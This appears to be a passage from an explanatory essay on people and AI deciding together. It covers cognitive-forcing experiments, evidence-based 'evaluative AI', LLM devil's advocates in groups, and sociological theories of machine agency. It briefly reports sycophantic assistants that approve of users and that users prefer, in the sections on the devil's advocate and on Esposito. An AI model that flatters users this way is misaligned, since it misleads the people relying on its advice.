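| | No AI | Answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
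| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing removed a good part of the automation bias, but far from all of it. People shown a wrong suggestion still did much worse than those who had no AI.

Forcing did not improve the overall result either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a rough calculation from adjusted averages suggests that forcing lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points where the AI was right, while raising it by 19 points where the AI was wrong. If this holds, forcing would lower total accuracy with a machine that is wrong on far fewer than one question in five, and would be worthwhile only where following a wrong answer is a worse mistake than rejecting a right one. The AI alone would have been right 75 per cent of the time, so even with forcing the pair fell far short of synergy.

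Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs that helped most were also the least popular, though their evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong, whichever design they had.

They also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. That was true when they counted only fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement ingredient. When they scored only the choice of ingredient to remove, people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't gained about equally.

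The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports slowing people down but does not show that having them answer first is the best way to do it. Asking for a first answer does have one advantage over a waiting time, because it records what the person thought without the machine.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

A system can also withhold its recommendation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this under the name "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Systems usually recommend an answer and justify it. In Miller's design, the person decides which possibility to examine, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any.

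Suppose a dermatologist tells the program she suspects that a mole is cancerous. The program might list the irregular edge as evidence for this and the even colour as evidence against it. She can then ask for the evidence for and against the mole being harmless, and compare the two answers. If the program gave only a percentage, she could only accept or distrust it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system on a statistical idea called weight of evidence. A feature supports a hypothesis if it is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

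weight of evidence = log [Pr(feature if true) / Pr(feature if false)]

If 60 per cent of cancerous moles and 20 per cent of harmless ones had an irregular edge, the ratio would be 3 and the weight positive. A feature equally common in both would have a weight of zero. In the experiments, people who received evidence in this form decided more accurately and relied less on the system than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. But they were slightly more likely than those with a recommendation to reject help when it was right.

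*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no such benefit. Showing participants evidence for and against slowed them down without improving their decisions, and many looked at the evidence only superficially. The two studies used different systems and tasks, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. But the second shows a weakness in the idea itself. Removing the system's verdict helps only if people do the extra work of weighing the evidence. Someone in a hurry can instead count the points on each side and treat the longer list as a recommendation.

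### A devil's advocate in the group

Group members who doubt the majority's view often keep quiet, and a second opinion on the screen does not solve this. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against whatever the group is about to decide. People dislike playing this role against their boss because it could hurt their careers, a risk that a language model does not face.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model that challenges a group's preferred choice among job applicants. The group's members have different information about the applicants. The model is instructed to identify the current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in at most 75 words. It must not invent facts or claim that one quality matters more than another, so the group still has to decide what it wants from an employee.

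*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports interviews with people who had worked in groups with such a model. One junior member felt less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought that if the group reached the same decision anyway, it was better to do without the AI and save the energy. The study hypothesises that a moderate amount of objection could improve decisions and make members want more of it, while too much would exhaust them and spoil the mood. The interviews cannot show whether the groups made fewer mistakes.

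A model instructed to oppose the majority does so whether the majority is right or wrong, so the fact that it objects carries no more information than a sycophantic assistant's agreement. It can help only by raising arguments or by giving quiet members an opening to speak. A Go program is a better critic because it objects only when it has found a better move.

A model can also support a group member who really disagrees, as in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). That seems more promising, since a member who disagrees usually has a reason, perhaps a fact that the others lack.

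### Would anyone choose such a system?

People may avoid systems that make their work harder. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the assistant that approved of them, and the junior who wanted to save energy had a reasonable concern. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that too much friction can also overload people and reduce their trust or performance. A company competing for subscribers has little reason to add delays and objections that its rivals leave out.

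This objection is strongest for products that users choose and pay for themselves. A hospital buys software for its radiologists and bears some of the consequences of missed tumours, so it can require them to record an opinion first even if they would rather not. It can also choose an arrangement with hardly any inconvenience, as in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where the software's objections went to a conference the clinic already held.

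A system can also let the person answer first and ask for her reasons only when its own answer differs. This would miss cases where both make the same error, but it would take much less of her time than a 30-second wait before every answer, and she would have less reason to click through the questions without reading them.

Go players are the most encouraging example, because they sought out the program that showed them their mistakes. They had good reason to, since leading professionals earn more than $100,000 a year in prize money and could see their play improve. Most people who ask an assistant about their work or family get no such proof that the criticism was worth hearing. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study spent about a quarter of an hour on it and could not switch the forcing off, so their fairly mild ratings are weak evidence that people would choose to keep such a system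 on for months.

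## Sociological accounts of people and machines acting together

A Go professional who plays a corner pattern she learned from a program makes the move herself, but she would probably never have made it without the program. Since the 1980s, sociologists have argued about whether the machine takes part in such an action or only serves the person who acts. Their dispute is about agency, the capacity to act, and it began with simpler machines, such as door closers and photocopiers.

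Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, notes that some sociologists study technology as infrastructure, such as a power grid, while others study it as an institution that constrains people much as traffic rules do. Still others treat technical things as participants in what people do. Their work bears most directly on joint decisions, but they disagree about what makes something a participant.

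### Latour: the gunman and the gun

Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded actor-network theory in the 1980s. The theory explains an action by the network of people and things that produces it, rather than by one person's will. In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) set out to "give activity back to objects". His best-known example comes from the American dispute over gun control. Supporters of control say that guns kill people, because holding a gun can turn a law-abiding citizen into a killer. The gun lobby answers that people kill people, and that a murderer without a gun would find another, less efficient way.

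Latour attributes a shooting to the man and the gun together, because the man with the gun does something that neither would do alone. As FutureLearn summarises his argument, the gun is neither the sole actor nor a neutral means to an end. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues quote his conclusion in *Moral agency without responsibility?*: "It is neither people nor guns that kill." He adds that responsibility must be shared among the "actants", his word for all the people and things that contribute to an action.

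Latour also distinguishes intermediaries from mediators. An intermediary passes something on unchanged, so anyone who knows the input can predict the output, while a mediator changes what it passes on. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, think that algorithms are nearly always mediators, because they select and weigh information as they process it.

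The "1x1" box in the Dutch benefits files was also a mediator, though it involved no sophisticated software. Parents were refused a payment plan because debt collectors misread it. An investigator who looked only for a malicious official would miss how this happened, and so would one who treated the box as a neutral record. An investigator using Latour's approach would find it by following what each person and thing does to the case as it passes from one to the next.

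Many critics nevertheless think that Latour goes too far in describing people and things in the same terms. A parent can ask the clerk why he refused her a payment plan, and if she shows him that his reason is a bad one, he can change his mind. She can't do this with the box. Schrape makes a similar point about one of Latour's own examples, the automatic door closer, which replaced porters and makes people pass through the door at its pace. Latour counts it as an actor because it makes a difference to what happens. How it does so seems secondary to him, although a porter can hold the door for someone on crutches because he understands why she is slow.

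*Algorithms as organizational figuration* (Dahlman, Gulbrandsen and Just, 2021) reports a related criticism from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Andreas Hepp, who find the idea of a network useful but think it leaves out the meanings that guide what people do. This matters in the Dutch case, where the tick caused harm because of what the clerks believed it meant.

In another 1994 article, Latour argued that nobody meets a pure human or a pure thing, and that people and things exchange properties and abilities. A clerk who can "recognise" a fraudster only by a tick on a form gets part of that ability from the form. The sociologist Matthias Wieser, whom Fritz and colleagues quote, adds that the agency of things means their power and resistance, not that they have intentions. This answers the charge that Latour attributes intentions to things, but it does not help the parent, who needs to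 know which members of the network can give her reasons and reverse the decision.

### Suchman: where people draw the line

Lucy Suchman began by studying how people use office copiers. Schrape recounts that she filmed users and found that even highly educated ones, including Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, could be overwhelmed. She concluded that people operate a machine by reacting to what it does, rather than by carrying out a finished plan. The machine reacts only to the little it can register, such as an open lid or a pressed button on a copier, but not a puzzled look or a question to a colleague.

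In her later work, Suchman argues that people draw the line between human and machine through the way they design, describe and use machines. Yet she doesn't conclude that the two sides are equal, which is her main difference from Latour. She has called on social scientists to challenge talk that mystifies the "agency" of AI.

In the hospitals van Voorst studied, staff differed in how much they left to the machine. The Dutch dermatologist treated a red warning as a reason to look again and still made the diagnosis himself. The Estonian laboratory staff called themselves overseers but, as far as van Voorst saw, used their program's findings without checking them.

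In both places, however, the two sides were unequal. The dermatologist could ask for more evidence or ignore the program, which had no control over the dermatologist. The Estonian program also had no means of disclosing that a drug company had paid for it.

Since people draw the line in practice, others can ask them to justify where they draw it. This applies to the Estonian staff too, although one might object that they simply drew it in a different place, not wrongly. They could have found out who had financed the program and tested some of its results. Suchman's close observation shows that they called themselves overseers without overseeing anything. To call this a mistake, one also needs a standard, such as whether anybody would notice an error.

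### Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer: agency in degrees

The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer look for a middle way between treating people and things alike and saying that only people act. In their "concept of gradual action", which Schrape describes, agency has three levels. At the lowest, someone or something makes a difference. At the next, it selects between courses of action, so it could have done otherwise. At the highest, one can explain its actions by its intentions.

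A door closer acts only at the lowest level, while a navigation system reaches the middle one by comparing routes. People also act at these levels, and not always at the highest. A customer seldom knows or cares whether a clerk or a program has processed an ordinary bank transfer. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer therefore want researchers to find out, in each situation, who or what acts at which level and how the action is divided among them.

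An airliner's flight is a good example of distributed action. Passengers say the pilot flew them to Paris, although the autopilot did much of the flying. On Air France 447, the crew set the course and the autopilot selected the movements that kept the aircraft on it, until ice blocked the speed sensors. Ice cannot choose what it does, but it made a difference to the flight because the co-pilots then had to select every movement themselves.

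This analysis shows that the pilots had intentions throughout the flight but suddenly had to select the movements themselves, a distinction that Latour's single category of actants would hide. Schrape cites an engineering textbook for the claim that today's autopilots can respond to any conceivable environmental condition. The autopilot of flight 447 responded to ice by switching off, so the claim is reassuring only if newer autopilots do more than hand control to the crew.

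The highest level is the most controversial because anyone can describe a machine as having intentions, for example by saying that an autopilot "wants" to stay at 35,000 feet. Fritz and colleagues point out that we normally explain an action by its purpose, as when a woman opens a window to air the room, and a natural event by its cause, as when a gust of wind blows the window open. Saying that the wind wanted to air the room would not make it an agent.

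Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply that human intentions are also less individual than people like to think. Much of what people do follows scripts learned from others, and if a culture can store such scripts, they see no reason why a machine could not. This is plausible for routine work, where an official who rejects an application because a box is empty may add nothing to the script. It is less plausible when an official sees that the rule was not meant for the case in front of her.

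Schrape therefore extends the model to five levels. The first four examples in the table come from earlier cases, and the last is his own.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effecting change | Altering a situation | The tick that cost Dutch parents a payment plan |
| Selecting | Choosing between given courses of action | The exchange's software, which either lets trading continue or pauses it |
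| Generating | Finding a new way to a given goal | A Go program that finds a strong move no professional would have considered |
| Intentional action | Explaining what one does by meanings shared with others | A judge who defends a lenient sentence for a 19-year-old |
| Cognitive transfer | Using experience from one area of life in another | John Boyd Dunlop, a vet used to working with rubber, who developed the air-filled bicycle tyre |

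In March 2025, Schrape thought that publicly known AI systems had only limited abilities on the two highest levels. The levels themselves do not depend on this judgement about the systems of the time. His evidence for human superiority also comes from exceptional people. He notes that AI has not yet produced a truly epoch-making song, but almost no people have either. For joint decisions, it would be fairer to compare the machine with an ordinary caseworker's everyday work.

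Still, "cognitive transfer" is a good name for what a person can contribute to a joint decision. In Meehl's broken-leg example, a person uses knowledge of fractures, learned for other reasons, to predict whether someone will go to the cinema.

### Esposito: communication without understanding

The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito thinks that sociologists should ask whether algorithms communicate, not whether they are intelligent. Her book *Artificial Communication* (2022) builds on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication works even though nobody can look into another person's mind. It requires someone to take something as a message and make sense of it. An algorithm can therefore be a partner in communication even though it does not act consciously, as Krasmann summarises Esposito's view in *Agency*.

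An early example was the chatbot ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, partly to demonstrate that a real dialogue between people and machines was impossible. It searched for keywords in what a user typed. If someone wrote that she had a problem with her mother, it asked her to say more about her family. Schrape recounts that some users nevertheless credited the program with emotions, to Weizenbaum's dismay.

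Esposito's view explains much of what happens when the woman from the earlier example asks a chat assistant about the quarrel with her sister. If she reads that she was "setting a boundary", she takes this as an opinion on her behaviour and responds to it, whatever produced the words. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply labelled as an AI's was just as influential, which fits the idea that the effect depends on how the reader interprets the message, not on a mind behind it.

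But current models may understand something. Schrape mentions studies in which they predicted what people will do almost as well as humans did. He also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks they are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from knowing what it should be. If Brooks is wrong, Esposito's title may soon be out of date.

Her defenders can answer that her theory works either way, since the reader has only the message in both cases. This is a strong reply, but if communication works the same with and without understanding, then the lack of understanding can't explain why sycophantic replies mislead people. Understanding also matters in practice, because a friend who says "you were right" has usually considered what the woman might be leaving out, while a fluent reply from an assistant is no proof that anything similar has happened. Krasmann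 adds that algorithms have no sense of the limits of their knowledge. At least one recent model fits her description, the small one in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### Kropp and Renner: a boy and his wristband

Most of these theories contrast a person who acts freely with a machine that runs automatically. The sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner think this contrast is misleading, and explain why with the story of a boy they call Noah, a composite drawn from two research projects on therapy with sensors.

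Noah is in kindergarten when the COVID-19 pandemic begins. He learns to wash his hands often and does it so conscientiously that it becomes automatic. Two years later it is a compulsion. He insists that the sink be perfectly clean and wants his father to use a different one. After three more years he finally gets therapy, and the family can take part in a trial of a smart wristband. It measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

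In this story Noah behaves automatically, and the wristband is supposed to help him decide for himself again. The wristband may also adjust the threshold for its signals as it collects data. Kropp and Renner call the result co-agency, a capacity to act that arises between people and machines. Goals can change too. The family may learn from the signals which situations stress Noah and start to avoid them, which his therapists do not want because avoidance would strengthen his fear.

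If the doctors doing colonoscopies in Poland did get into the habit of waiting for the software's box, they had become more automatic, much like Noah at the sink. On this view, their ability to find growths belonged to a way of working that included the software, so it is unsurprising that it changed when the software was off.

Kropp and Renner also argue that responsibility arises in the whole network and cannot be assigned to separate people or machines. They acknowledge the danger that therapists, technicians and parents may each assume somebody else is taking care of a problem. So they stress that people and machines remain unequal, since people can deliberately change a technology and only people authorise its use. Their seven guidelines include recommendations that designers keep such systems open to revision and that users remain able to decide without them, as pilots practise landing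 without an autopilot.

The guidelines are sensible, but they conflict with part of the theory. If particular people authorised the wristband, one can ask them to answer for it. The statement that technology cannot change itself also seems inconsistent with a wristband that adjusts its own threshold. Noah's story ends before he tries the device, so it illustrates co-agency without testing whether that idea describes the situation better than a simpler account, in which a boy uses a useful tool and might become dependent on it.

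### Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner: old mechanisms with new partners

Researchers can also leave agency undefined and study how people's behaviour changes when a machine joins in, as Tsvetkova and colleagues do for groups and markets. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews such research, focusing on three mechanisms that sociologists know from human groups: categorisation, reciprocity and authority.

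Categorisation means placing someone in a group and forming expectations of them on that basis. In an experiment by Cui and Yasseri, teams worked under a manager described as a human or an AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. Participants who did not receive an award judged female AI managers particularly harshly. Describing the AI as female was enough to bring in a prejudice about women in charge, even though gender has no bearing on how a program works.

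Reciprocity means returning what one receives. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) studied it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Participants played repeatedly against a person or a bot, and the researchers told them either truthfully or falsely which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing against a bot. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that people can respond to a partner's cooperation without feeling that they owe the partner anything.

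A machine can also disturb reciprocity between people. Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of participants steer robotic vehicles by remote control in a task that required them to give way to each other. With automatic steering assistance, they took turns less often, and the effect persisted after the researchers switched the assistance off.

Yasseri and colleagues illustrate authority with an invented example in which software recommends how to divide work among employees. In one firm, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, the same recommendation takes effect unless an employee can justify an exception. The software has more influence in the second firm, although it is no better there.

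These sociological accounts lack a real example, but Kentucky provides one. Albright found that when the state added a recommendation to scores that most judges already had, the recommendation by itself made them more lenient, even though the points table had not changed.

This may not call for a new branch of sociology, since authority and prejudice are among the oldest subjects in the field and a clerk could have added up Kentucky's points by hand. Yasseri and colleagues reply that familiar mechanisms work differently when one partner is a machine. Cooperation between people usually creates an obligation, whereas a bot can cooperate perfectly and be owed nothing. Their argument is persuasive for reciprocity, where experiments support it, but weaker for authority, because a printed guideline also has authority without understanding anything.

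Sociological accounts of people and machines acting together draw cautious conclusions from the evidence. Much of it comes from encounters between one person and one machine, and a habit that persists after an experiment is not yet a social norm. Christin's fieldwork on the gap between the planned and actual use of algorithms also suggests that official rules are a poor guide to how much influence algorithms have.

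### Does calling machines agents let people off?

Fritz and colleagues think philosophers and sociologists should stop calling machines agents. They examine three philosophers who do so and argue that the word adds nothing to the explanation or makes it harder to find out who is responsible.

Luciano Floridi counts a system as an agent if, described abstractly enough, it interacts with its surroundings, works autonomously and adapts. He considers it a moral agent if its actions have good or bad consequences, but does not hold it responsible, because responsibility requires intentions. Fritz and colleagues object that an avalanche also has bad consequences, yet nobody calls it a moral agent. Engineers can repair or switch off a faulty program without calling it a moral agent, and using that label may give the people behind the program an excuse.

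Peter-Paul Verbeek, who builds on Latour, holds that moral agency exists only in the combination of people and technology. Fritz and colleagues value this as a description but object that it leaves no way to identify who is responsible. They view Deborah Johnson's account most favourably. She distinguishes the causal effect of a machine, the intentional action of a person, and the "triadic agency" of user, designer and machine together, and she holds only people responsible. Fritz and colleagues object that she uses the word "agency" for all three, although they are different things.

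The Dutch benefits affair supports their worry. The sentence "the algorithm discriminated against foreign parents" is true in a sense, but it leaves out the officials who made citizenship a risk factor and those who told the regulator that they had not used nationality to select people.

A stricter vocabulary would not have solved the problem, though. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm, from the software to the developers of its basic algorithms. The hard part is choosing among the seven that are people or organisations. People can also blame a human agent too readily, as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone shows. Beckers and Teubner treat people and algorithms as one actor so that somebody has to pay for the harm.

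Some writers attribute agency to machines without wanting to excuse people. Krasmann writes that algorithms have agency because they act on us, but also that people could switch the machines off at any time. That is true of a single machine, but being able to switch it off gives people less control than it seems to. On 6 May 2010, many trading firms switched off their programs, which left the market with even fewer buyers.

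### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Latour's theory is the hardest to test because it counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, so no observation can show that a thing made a difference without acting. It is better to judge his approach as a method, by whether researchers who use it find links, such as the ticked box, that others overlook.

Esposito's account and that of Yasseri and colleagues lead to different expectations. If people respond to a message whatever produced it, labelling it as the work of a person or a machine should matter little. The label should matter a great deal if machines change how people categorise their partners and what they feel they owe them. So far it has made no difference to the influence of advice about personnel decisions or quarrels, but it did make a difference in the prisoner's dilemma and in Glickman and Sharot's study of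 faces. The label may affect people's sense of obligation more than their use of information, though the study of faces does not fit this explanation. An experiment could test it by giving participants useful advice from a supposed person or a supposed program, and later a chance to return the favour by giving up something of their own. If the explanation is right, the label should affect whether they return the favour more than whether they use the advice.

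The levels of agency suggest that a machine's share in a decision depends largely on what it can do. Yasseri and colleagues put more weight on the rules for using it. A social services department could compare the two by giving some caseworkers a simple score and others a system that also proposes different ways to help the family, then requiring half of each group to justify in writing any decision against the machine. If the requirement changes decisions more than the more capable system does, the rules matter more. Evidence from Kentucky suggests that they do, but the reform there did not vary the quality of the score.

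The important test of co-agency is how people perform once the machine is gone. Researchers could take detection software away from colonoscopy doctors, telling a random half that it will return next week and the other half that it will not. If only the doctors who expect it back overlook more growths, the decline comes from their arrangement with the software, as Kropp and Renner would expect. If both groups overlook more, and the decline lasts, the doctors have lost a skill, and the older idea of deskilling is enough to explain the result.

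A researcher could test Suchman's view by installing the same program in several hospitals and recording who checks what and who the staff say made the diagnosis. Suchman would expect the answers to vary between hospitals and to differ from the official descriptions. If the answers were the same everywhere, the program's design would explain more than local practice does.

Fritz and colleagues worry partly about the right use of a word, which no experiment can settle. But they also fear that the word gives people an excuse, and this is easy to test. Two groups of mock jurors could read accounts of the Dutch affair that differ only in wording, one version with "the system selected families" and the other with "officials used a program to select families". If both groups blame the officials equally, the choice of words matters less than Fritz and colleagues think.
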